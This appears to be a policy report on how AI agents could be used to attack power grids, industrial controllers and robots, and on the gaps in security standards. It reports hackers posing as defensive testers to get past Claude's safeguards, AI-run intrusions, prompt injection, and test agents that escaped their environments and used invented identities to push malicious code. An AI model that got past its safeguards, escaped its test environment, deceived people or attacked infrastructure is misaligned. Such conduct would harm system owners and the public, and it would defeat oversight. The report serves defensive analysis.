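In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model Claude to carry out most of a spying operation. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), is the most detailed account. The company blames a Chinese state-sponsored group, with "high confidence" according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by presenting their requests as defensive testing by a cybersecurity firm.

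The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Qasim (2025) reported in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the hackers breached only a small number of the targets.

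Claude's share of the work does not measure how much of the difficulty it handled. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps. Somebody also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and it has reasons both to play down the misuse of its product and to advertise what the product can do.

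The hackers wanted to copy information, which requires only finding the files. Controlling machinery is harder because producing a particular physical effect requires knowing how the equipment will respond.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating.

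Epoch AI, a research group, compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It distinguished finding a flaw in software from developing an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of the flaw. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

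The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly published serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so much of the increase may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. They had reportedly already used several other AI tools, which may have found the other flaws first.

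For devices already on roofs and in factories, skill at developing exploits is probably more important than skill at finding new flaws, because many of these devices run old firmware with published flaws. However, Epoch AI's benchmarks mostly involve browsers, web applications and other ordinary software, so the same lead may not hold for inverter or robot firmware.

### Tests on simulated networks

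The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can link many steps into a complete attack. Its main simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

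AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the April results, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a newer version of the model. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

| Simulation | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
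| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |

In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of Cooling Tower, so that failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to complete the simulation. With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence, and the improvement from three to six on The Last Ones could be partly luck.

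AISI also made the simulations easier than most real networks. Each model started with access to the network, so it didn't have to break in. Nobody defended the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore cannot say how well these abilities would work against a defended system.

Its other measure is the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, expressed as the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its earlier estimate of every eight months. At the new rate it would grow nearly sixfold in a year, rather than nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. They completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours,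 so those tasks can no longer measure the limits of the best models.

Newer models have improved on these results. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The article also reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed by about four months on short tasks and seven months on the simulated networks. AISI found that this lag had narrowed since 2025.

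Kimi K3, another open-weight model, still produced no full exploits on a separate set of 41 tasks, while leading US models produced them in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Anthropic could stop the 2025 espionage campaign because the hackers were using its service, and when someone runs a downloaded model, no provider is watching for misuse.

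### Tests on industrial targets

*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026), an Axios article, describes nearly 17,000 tests that the cybersecurity company Frenos published in October 2026. The tests measured how well ten models could plan attacks on industrial systems. In 2,520 of them, a model tried to produce a complete attack plan from information about a target. Three models succeeded in about 90% of these attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%.

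Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot find out why supposedly similar ones differed so much. Nobody carried out the plans, and a plan that is correct on paper can still fail because a valve sticks, a network map is out of date or an engineer notices something odd. However, the researchers used simple software to guide the models, and Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas said better software could have improved the scores.

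Researchers at the security company Forescout worked with real equipment, using Claude to help adapt an existing attack on one industrial controller to a different model. Jones (2026) reported in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies for such controllers. But the researchers still had to give it significant guidance, and the process accidentally destroyed some hardware, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). An agent may therefore be able to break a device without being able to control what it does. This would still harm the device's owner, but an attack on a grid would depend on predictable effects across many devices.

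Defenders can use the same abilities. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes work with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, where researchers used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Imitating the attacks this way took far less time than usual, so operators could test their defences more often.

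### AI-assisted intrusions into industrial systems

The best-documented real case is an intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico in January 2026. It was part of a larger campaign against Mexican government organisations, which Gambit Security uncovered. Dragos helped to investigate and examined more than 350 files that the intruder had left, most of them programs written by AI. It describes its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

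Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data. Claude wrote all 17,000 lines of one program and kept revising it according to what worked, which cut days or weeks of development to hours. The intruder showed no real knowledge of industrial systems and had not set out to attack one. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server connected to the industrial side, recognised its importance and suggested it as a target. Claude then tried to log in, but every attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the industrial network by another route.

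In this case, Claude supplied industrial knowledge that its user lacked, but a working login check stopped it. The techniques were already public. Dragos said its investigations had found no AI agents disrupting infrastructure on their own, and that current models did not provide new abilities specific to industrial systems.

Dragos made that assessment before a wave of attacks in the summer of 2026. In August, the US National Security Agency and other agencies warned that hackers were using AI-written programs, disguised as monitoring tools, against a common line of industrial controllers. The NSA (2026) listed energy generation and distribution among the targeted sectors. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reported that the agencies called the activity "an active threat". The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason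 University notes that the activity was mostly exploration and testing, with no confirmed destruction.

At about the same time, hackers changed the water pressure in some American towns, and officials advised residents to boil their water. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reports that the controllers in the agencies' warning played a key role in the attacks on water systems. It is therefore plausible that AI-written programs contributed to a physical effect, but the public accounts do not establish this. Those accounts describe people using AI to write tools and give no sign of an agent acting alone. Sabin also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant without affecting the wider electricity supply, but gives no evidence that AI was involved.

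### The agent on a humanoid robot

*Cybersecurity AI*, the short paper on the Unitree G1, describes an experiment with an AI agent running on this remotely updatable humanoid robot. Researchers installed a security-testing agent on the robot's own computer and had it look for weaknesses in the systems the robot could contact, including the manufacturer's cloud service.

The agent listed the robot's connections and possible ways to attack them. It tried to connect to the manufacturer's servers anonymously, but they refused the connection. It also prepared to log in with credentials taken from the robot, but the researchers blocked those attempts for ethical reasons. The agent therefore never logged in to the manufacturer's cloud, and the paper describes no harmful update, no command to another robot and no physical harm.

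The paper claims that the agent showed "autonomous exploitation capability", but these results show only exploration and preparation. It also says that the agent did not trigger any defences, but doesn't explain how the researchers would have known about an alarm on the manufacturer's side. The lead author works for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software, and the paper recommends AI-based defences of the same kind.

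The experiment does illustrate a problem with trusted devices. A manufacturer's servers normally accept connections from its own robots, so an agent running on a robot already has a connection that an outsider would have to obtain. The paper doesn't say where the agent's language model ran. The G1's small computer could hardly have held a frontier model, so an agent like this would probably stop working if it lost its link to the model.

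### Where agents have legitimate access

A compromised agent that already has an account on a system does not need to break in. That access could matter most in a vendor's code and release systems, on fleet-management platforms and inside utilities. Little public information exists about how much access energy and robotics companies have given agents to any of these.

Coding agents can read source code, propose changes and run tests. An agent with only those permissions could introduce a harmful change, but someone else would have to approve, sign and release it. If the same agent can also approve its own changes or start a release, the company has given up the separation of duties that Moran and colleagues recommend. No inverter or robot manufacturer is known to have said publicly that an agent can sign its firmware.

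An exercise at AISI suggests that limits on an agent's access may not be enough on their own. The institute asked several models to look for weaknesses in its source code and live systems. They found and exploited critical flaws that staff had not known about, including some in its software supply chain. AISI fixed these flaws before reporting them. The most capable models combined several flaws to move between systems and reach data they had no permission to see. These models were acting at the institute's request, but a hijacked or misaligned agent with similar starting access might find the same openings. Many device manufacturers also have fewer security staff than a government institute that specialises in AI.

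Fleet-management platforms already use software to decide automatically, for example, when thousands of home batteries should charge. That software usually chooses from a few permitted actions, but an AI agent with an ordinary employee's login could use every function the login allows, including those the agent's designers never expected it to need.

Documented uses at utilities are more modest. In June 2026 Dragos launched an assistant that lets security analysts ask questions about equipment, flaws and network activity in plain language. According to SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026), the intended customers include operators of power grids and water systems, and analysts keep the final decision. A compromised assistant could mislead an analyst or hide a warning, but it could not switch anything off unless the utility also connected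 it to the controls.

### Hijacked agents

Outsiders can hijack an agent with text. Language models read instructions and data in the same form, so an agent asked to summarise a web page may obey a command hidden in the page. This is called prompt injection, and developers have found no complete defence against it. Even agents built for security work are vulnerable, and *Cybersecurity AI* cites a 2025 study by Mayoral-Vilches and Per Mannermaa Rynning about hijacking them this way.

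In July 2025, an outsider got a harmful instruction into an official release of Amazon's AI coding assistant. The instruction was for the agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. It did not work as written, and Amazon said no customers' resources were affected. The people who installed the release had no reason to distrust it, because it came through the normal update channel.

There is no public example of a hijacked agent sending commands or firmware to physical devices. The risk depends on what an agent reads as well as what it can do. An agent that handles customer messages while logged in to a fleet platform would read text from strangers and could act on it.

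### Misused agents

The strongest evidence is for misuse. In both the espionage campaign and the Monterrey intrusion, the agents did what their users wanted. Neither user worked for the organisations under attack or had legitimate access to their systems.

In the other form of misuse, a manufacturer or fleet operator would direct its own agent to cause harm. No such case is public. An agent would add little here, since a company can disable its own products with ordinary software, as owners of Deye inverters say happened in 2024. But using an agent might reduce the number of employees who have to take part, and so the number who could refuse or report it.

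### Misaligned agents

Agents have also caused trouble without being told to. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that agents had left their test environments and reached other organisations' systems without consent, according to Red Sky Alliance's *llm cyber capability (2)*.

AISI reported another incident, which occurred during a comparison of two simulated networks across seven models and 122 runs. Agents invented identities and tried to get a malicious contribution into a real open-source project. AISI was not monitoring the agents as they worked and discovered the attempts afterwards, according to CPO Magazine. AISI is still investigating.

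As CPO Magazine points out, these agents were still working towards the goal of the test, so they were not fully misaligned. But their methods, which included deceiving strangers, departed from their instructions. These accounts contain no evidence that any agent had the goal of damaging infrastructure or gaining power for itself.

Whether an agent intends harm may not matter much to a device manufacturer. Firmware commonly contains open-source code, so a malicious contribution to one of those open-source projects could end up in a signed update. An agent with no hostile aim could also do harm if it was told to fix a fault in a fleet as quickly as possible and skipped a staged release to save time.

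### What agents make cheaper

A compromised AI agent could most clearly reduce the need for expertise. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios that hackers once might have needed to buy a device or study its technical manuals before attacking it. A model has already learned from many such manuals and can switch between products. For example, the man who gained access to thousands of DJI vacuums used an AI assistant to work out how they communicated.

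A compromised AI agent could supply knowledge of how industrial machinery works, and attackers' lack of that knowledge has protected many plants. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) covers roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky recorded in the second quarter of 2026. Most involved ordinary methods such as phishing and ransomware. In the few that reached machinery, the outcome depended on whether the attackers understood it. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who understood the refrigeration system destroyed its compressors.

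Agents also reduce the human labour an attack requires. The Monterrey intruder had tools written and revised within hours, and could target several systems at once. A state intelligence service can already assign a team to such work, so agents would help it less than they would help a small group or one person.

Patience is another advantage of an AI agent. "AI doesn't have the problem with patience," Thomas told Axios. But well-funded human attackers can wait too. At the large Polish heat and power plant, suspicious activity began nine months before attackers tried to erase its data.

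Agents can work in parallel, as the espionage campaign against 30 targets shows. But copies of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so a defender who learns to recognise one copy may be able to recognise the others.

### What agents do not remove

Expertise and extra labour can't overcome every obstacle. For example, an agent can't reach a signing key kept on hardware with no network connection unless a person connects that hardware. But if agents write more code than people can review carefully, an approver becomes more likely to sign harmful code, even though the key stays secure.

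Hardware also sets limits. An agent cannot make a 5-kilowatt inverter deliver 50 kilowatts, reach a device that has no connection, or override a mechanical switch that cuts the power, but it can override a limit that exists only in software if it has permission to change that software. The structure of a network can also limit what an agent can do. SANS, a security training organisation, concluded from Dragos's industrial cases that well-separated networks made the same intrusions slower, easier to detect and easier to manage.

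A grid's reserves work the same way whether a storm, a human attacker or an AI agent causes a loss of supply. An agent might be better at analysing a grid's weak points, but it would still need control of enough equipment in the right places.

Manual repair can help defenders because people can replace a damaged controller or reload a clean backup without the network that the agent has compromised, as the staff of the second Polish heat and power plant did. It can also help the attacker by slowing recovery. Defenders' AI agents can help write new firmware, but they cannot install it by hand on 200,000 roofs. The Israeli food producer's engineers spent most of a week rebuilding one refrigeration system, partly because the new compressors did not match the old ones.

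### The sceptical case

Sceptics can point out that skilled people have had years to carry out a fleet-wide attack and have not done it. Even the state-backed attackers in Poland did not destabilise the grid. If physical limits, fear of retaliation or a lack of motive have held such teams back, then making expertise easier to get will not change much.

Current agents also have weaknesses that matter more in real attacks than in tests. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested frontier systems on realistic networks and found them "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". Their results varied widely between runs, and they struggled with long sequences of actions after the first break-in. These weaknesses would especially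 hinder an attack that has to stay hidden while it spreads through a fleet of devices.

A further objection is that a misaligned agent could shut itself down by causing a long blackout. AI systems run in data centres, which need electricity, cooling, communications and a steady supply of replacement parts. Backup generators can cover an outage for a while, but they need fuel deliveries. A long blackout could also shut down the industries that keep the agent's hardware working. An agent able to plan such an attack should be able to foresee these effects.

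The last objection applies only to an agent with long-term aims of its own that would be deliberately destroying the power supply it relies on. It does not apply to a hijacked or misused agent, whose human controller may be willing to lose it. An agent running in one country could also disrupt another country's grid without losing power. And the agents in the 2026 test incidents were pursuing narrow goals, so a future agent might cause an outage without considering the effect on itself.

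The evidence about reliability is stronger, but it will probably be outdated soon. About a month after failing Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed it. Noisy activity matters only where someone is monitoring for it, and the Polish wind and solar farms had no staff on site. Fear of retaliation may restrain some states, but they are not the only possible attackers. The Monterrey intruder had no apparent background in industrial systems, and people like that benefit most from easier access to expertise.

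The lack of a public case is evidence that such attacks are difficult or unattractive, but some attempts may have gone unrecognised, as the attack on the second Polish plant nearly did. If an agent used a valid account, investigators would need records of what the agent had read and done to tell an attack from an ordinary error.

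## What attacker do grid and robot security standards assume?

Security standards for grids and robots mostly assume that the attacker is a person or organisation starting outside the system. The insiders they consider are employees and contractors. An AI agent fits neither description well, because it can supply skills that its user lacks and may already have a valid account. Binding rules also protect large power plants far better than rooftop devices, although thousands of small devices together can matter as much as one large plant.

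### The IEC 62443 security levels

The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop the IEC 62443 family, the best-known security standards for industrial equipment. These standards grade protection by the kind of attack it should withstand. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, a reference page on industrial systems, lists five levels, starting with SL 0, which requires no protection. ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles*, from an alliance that promotes the standards, gives the wording for the highest level.

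| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial systems | High |

These definitions do not name types of attacker, but people who teach the standards usually do. OT Security Notes' *IEC 62443 SL Mapping* (2026) assigns amateur hackers and disgruntled employees to SL 2, activist hackers and organised crime to SL 3, and states to SL 4. The help pages of PLCnext, an industrial control platform, illustrate SL 1 with a maintenance worker who disregards the rules.

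A plant owner can set different security levels for different parts of a site. The owner groups equipment into zones by risk, and the communication links between zones are called conduits. According to the IEC, a risk assessment then sets a target level for each zone and conduit. Suppliers state which level a product can meet, and the owner checks whether the installed system reaches the target. Each higher level adds requirements. For example, the standard for whole systems requires multi-factor login from untrusted networks at SL 3, and requires two people to approve actions with serious consequences only at SL 4.

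The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends SL 2 as the minimum for off-the-shelf products, because SL 1 covers only casual or accidental misuse. The institute runs ISASecure, a certification programme based on the standards, so it gains when buyers ask for higher levels, but its reasoning is sound for any device that strangers can reach. An ISASecure paper says that attackers' means, resources, skills and motivation have all increased significantly.

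### What an AI agent does to the scale

The four measures on the IEC scale rise together, so an attacker with specialist skill is also expected to have money and a strong motive. That was reasonable when learning to attack a turbine controller took years. The intruder at the Monterrey water utility, who relied on Claude for industrial knowledge, does not fit this pattern. The intruder's own skill matches SL 2, but with Claude's help the intruder had access to some of the knowledge expected only at SL 3.

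The definitions can still work if assessors grade the whole attack, including its tools, instead of the person behind it. Choosing a target level is harder. An owner who chose SL 2 because no state or specialist gang would bother with a small plant was relying on a shortage of skilled attackers. If an agent can supply the skill, more people can attempt an SL 3 attack, including some with little money and only a weak motive. This conclusion follows from the recent cases and is not stated in the standard.

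*SoK* (2026), an academic review of frontier AI and critical infrastructure, includes research questions about who can now carry out attacks that once required state sponsorship. It treats moving from office computers to industrial equipment as a separate problem because industrial protocols and strict timing create additional barriers. An agent that is excellent at breaking into company networks may therefore rank lower on the IEC scale than its general hacking results suggest.

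Some plants may still not need SL 4. A login check stopped the agent in Monterrey, and many of the devices that attackers damaged in Poland still had factory passwords. Bringing many neglected sites up to SL 2 would probably reduce the risk more than bringing a few well-secured ones up to SL 4.

The scale also leaves out the access an attacker already has. The teaching notes put a disgruntled employee at SL 2 because such a person has few resources and ordinary skills, but that employee may have permission to stop a turbine. An agent with a valid account is likewise already inside the zone's boundary.

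The main limit on such an agent is what its account allows it to do. IEC 62443 has requirements for this, including that users have only the permissions they need. It requires software to identify itself from SL 2, but requires each piece of software to have a unique identity only from SL 3. Below SL 3, an agent could share an identity with other programs, and an investigator might be unable to tell from the login records which one had acted.

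### NERC's binding rules

IEC 62443 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes compulsory standards for the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. About 1,673 US organisations have to follow NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, according to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026).

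The CIP standards grade control systems by how much their loss or misuse could harm the grid, with little regard to who the attacker is. A power plant usually reaches the medium-impact category at 1,500 megawatts. Owners of medium- and high-impact systems must use multi-factor authentication when people log in remotely, verify the source and integrity of new software where the supplier provides a way to do so, and manage the risks from their suppliers. Most systems are low impact and have far fewer requirements.

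The low-impact standard, CIP-003, is changing in stages. *CIP low impact from the ground up*, a guide by Folkerth, includes its three approved versions. Folkerth works for one of NERC's regional bodies but writes in a personal capacity.

- Since 1 April 2026, owners have had to know when a vendor has remote access, be able to disable it, and detect malicious traffic that arrives through it.
- From 1 July 2028, the rules will also protect virtual machines and the computers they share.
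- From 1 July 2029, owners will have to authenticate every remote user, protect login details in transit, and look for malicious traffic in all communication with the outside.

Before the first of these changes, NERC required similar vendor controls only for more critical systems, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023). Folkerth argues that effective access controls could have prevented the compromise of the Polish energy sites, where attackers got in through a firewall with vulnerable software.

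FERC approved the 2029 version because a coordinated attack on many low-impact sites could have a much greater effect than an attack on any one of them. Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, objected that the standard requires owners to detect intruders but not to respond to them. FERC acknowledged that the standard contains no explicit duty to respond except after a disruption, but pointed out that owners must already have incident response plans. It left the rest to NERC's later work.

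Haddad also warned that fast-changing threats can make an assessment obsolete, and wanted regular reviews. FERC declined to order a new study because NERC was already doing similar work. The recommendations behind the 2029 version date from 2022, so they will be seven years old when owners have to comply. They also predate all the AI-assisted intrusions described above.

### The coverage gap by size

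NERC applies its standards only to some generators. NAES, an energy consultancy, puts the traditional registration threshold at 75 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a measure of capacity close to megawatts, with a grid connection of at least 100 kilovolts. NERC has since extended registration to solar, wind and battery plants of at least 20 MVA that connect at 60 kilovolts or more. It calls their owners and operators Category 2. The extension did not address distributed energy resources (DERs), according to Steptoe's *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs*, and even a large plant can fall outside it if it connects to a line that counts as local distribution.

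| Installation | Position under the CIP standards |
|---|---|
| Plant of 1,500 megawatts or more | Usually medium impact, with extensive requirements |
| Smaller plant above the traditional threshold | Usually low impact, with the basic requirements of CIP-003 |
| Category 2 plant | Registered with NERC, but the CIP standards do not apply |
| Small solar farm or rooftop system | Neither registered nor covered |
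| Platform that controls many small devices | Outside the enforceable security requirements |

NERC requires registration at 20 megawatts, which is 4,000 times the capacity of a 5-kilowatt household inverter. The imaginary vendor has remote access to 200,000 such inverters, and their combined capacity of 1 gigawatt equals that of 50 of the smallest registered plants. The CIP standards would still cover none of this fleet, because each inverter is far below the threshold and the vendor does not own a power plant.

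NERC acknowledges the problem in its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026). The roadmap found that most of the grid's operational technology (OT), meaning the computers and controllers that monitor or run physical equipment, now lies outside the medium- and high-impact rules, and that attackers could combine small compromises into large effects. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an attack on a widely used cloud service for distributed energy resources (DERs) takes 1,500 megawatts of solar power offline. A single plant of that size would normally fall under the medium-impact rules. NERC vice president Soo Jin Kim told the American Public Power Association that the operating environment is "evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development".

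The roadmap recommends requiring multi-factor login for remote users of low-impact systems and studying which minimum controls Category 2 plants need. It recommends only continued monitoring for companies that aggregate small devices and for vehicle chargers. These recommendations match the industry's priorities. Texas RE's *CIP Roadmap* (2026) presents a survey ranking in which supply chain attacks came first, the compromise of Category 2 plants fifteenth, and attacks on aggregators' control systems seventeenth.

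Leaving households out is reasonable. FERC estimated that complying with the 2029 version would cost a small company about $34,000, many times the price of a household inverter, and few homeowners could run an incident response plan. It makes more sense to regulate whoever can reach many devices at once. Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity in Power Grids*, note that aggregators communicate with small devices over the internet and so bypass the traditional boundaries of industrial networks entirely. They recommend analysing these platforms explicitly under IEC 62443, though the standard does not require this.

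The same review gives a small example of a problem affecting multiple sites. In 2019, an attack on the US solar and wind company sPower made its firewalls restart repeatedly for more than 12 hours. No customers lost power, but the company intermittently lost contact with about 500 megawatts of generation in three states.

### Standards for inverters

Rules for the product itself could fill part of the gap. IEEE 1547, the main US standard for connecting DERs to the grid, becomes binding where a state or utility adopts it. The 2018 edition requires each device to have a communication interface and to obey commands to limit its output or stop, but it has no detailed security requirements for that interface. A companion document, IEEE 1547.3, covers access, updates and suppliers, but it is only a guide. A regulator that adopts only the main standard therefore requires devices to accept commands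 but sets few rules about who may send them.

The testing company UL Solutions and the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory introduced UL 2941 in 2023. It sets requirements that laboratories can test, including some for access control and software updates, and is also voluntary. The industry group SunSpec Alliance offers a further certification, described in its *What Manufacturers Need to Know Now* (2026). This certification calls for signed firmware, a different default password for each device and logs of unauthorised access attempts, in line with IEC 62443's requirements for components.

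SunSpec published that document to promote its certification after the US restricted foreign-made inverters, but it rates the certification's coverage of software and hardware inventories as partial. A full hardware inventory would need a new requirement. Without one, a certified inverter could still contain an undocumented radio.

These product standards protect best against an outsider who guesses a password or sends unsigned firmware, and less well against a harmful instruction sent from a valid vendor account.

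### The EU's electricity code

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2024/1366, which entered into force in June 2024, is a binding cybersecurity code for cross-border electricity flows. It grades organisations by how much a cyberattack on them could disturb those flows. High-impact organisations must apply minimum security controls, and critical-impact organisations must apply advanced ones. Both must set security conditions for their suppliers. The code takes effect in stages because the authorities must first assess the risks and identify these organisations.

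Because the code grades organisations, it could in principle cover a company that operates many small devices, which NERC's plant-by-plant thresholds miss. It is less clear how far the code applies to an inverter manufacturer that sells no electricity but keeps remote access to everything it has sold. A grid company can impose conditions on such a manufacturer when buying its equipment, but has no such contract for the inverters that households buy.

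### Rules for robots

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts, one on the robot and one on the workplace around it. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity, but only as far as it affects safety. It requires manufacturers and installers to consider whether an attacker could create a physical hazard. It does not address the theft of video from a robot's camera, which would be a privacy failure. ISO 10218 is voluntary, though manufacturers commonly use it to show that they meet legal requirements.

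ISO 10218 suits a robot arm better than a walking robot. An arm can usually stop safely, whereas legged robots correct their balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, according to Sabouri, and a 50-millisecond delay can make one miss a step on the stairs. ISO has been developing a separate standard for industrial robots that must actively balance. ISO 10218 does not cover consumer robots such as vacuums.

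The EU Machinery Regulation is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers most robots sold in the EU, but not ordinary household appliances. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect safety-related software against accidental and deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence when somebody changes that software. For machines whose behaviour evolves as they run, the control system must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space.

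### Rules for vehicles

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new vehicle types in countries that apply it, and UN Regulation 156 sets similar conditions for software updates. In the EU, both have covered all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2024. The United States does not take part in this approval system, and its federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

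Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage security throughout a vehicle's life, monitor attacks, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. An annex lists the threats they must consider, including staff who abuse their access to the manufacturer's servers, tampering with over-the-air updates, and theft of the keys that protect those updates. Of the rules discussed here, this annex comes closest to describing a fleet-wide attack through the manufacturer's own systems. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect updates and record which vehicles they affect. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

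Both regulations rely on the manufacturer to defend against attacks. When Ruter found that Yutong could in theory stop its buses, part of the concern was whether a manufacturer should have that power at all. Regulation 155 covers how well the manufacturer protects its access, but does not give a bus operator the right to refuse that access.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers inverters, batteries and robots. It applies to most products with digital elements sold in the EU, including those from foreign manufacturers. Cars and buses are exempt because they have their own approval rules. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

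From then on, products must have secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access. Manufacturers must assess risks, draw up a software bill of materials and provide security updates for at least five years in most cases, or longer if people can expect to use the product for longer, as with inverters.

The Act also covers cloud services that the manufacturer is responsible for and that a product needs in order to work. The DJI vacuums, for example, exposed their data because the company's servers did not check which customer owned which device. A law covering only the vacuum itself would not have addressed this flaw. However, DJI says the vacuum already held several security certifications, so a certificate under the Act will not guarantee that anyone has tested the part that is vulnerable.

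The Act as adopted does not list inverters as "important" or "critical" products, so their manufacturers can generally assess their own compliance. Products sold before December 2027 need to meet the main requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later, although the reporting duty covers them too. Most inverters now on European roofs will therefore never have to meet the design requirements.

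Until then, EU rules for radio equipment offer some protection. Since August 2025, they have required internet-connected radio products to include safeguards against harm to networks. The rules cover an inverter with Wi-Fi or a cellular modem, but not one with only a network cable.

The Act could also make update channels more important. Where appropriate, it requires products to install security updates automatically by default, with an option to turn this off. That will fix known flaws faster, but more devices will then automatically install any update that carries the manufacturer's signature.

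### Official guidance on AI in industrial systems

None of these standards and laws was written for plants that give an AI agent access to their controls. The most direct official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US agency CISA published on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary and covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents. It says that current international AI standards mostly concern ordinary IT systems.

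The guide has four principles: understand AI, decide whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The second starts with whether an older, simpler technology would do the job. In an invented example, a company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead sets limits on false alarms and network use before recommending the system.

The agencies advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial systems, because the models can produce plausible but false information. The agencies also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since problems can escalate before staff notice them.

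The guide recommends designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the plant. Logs should identify the AI separately from people and other machines. Operators should be able to switch off AI features in the products they buy and fall back on conventional automation or manual control. They should also maintain their staff's manual skills, which may fade if staff rely on AI for too long.

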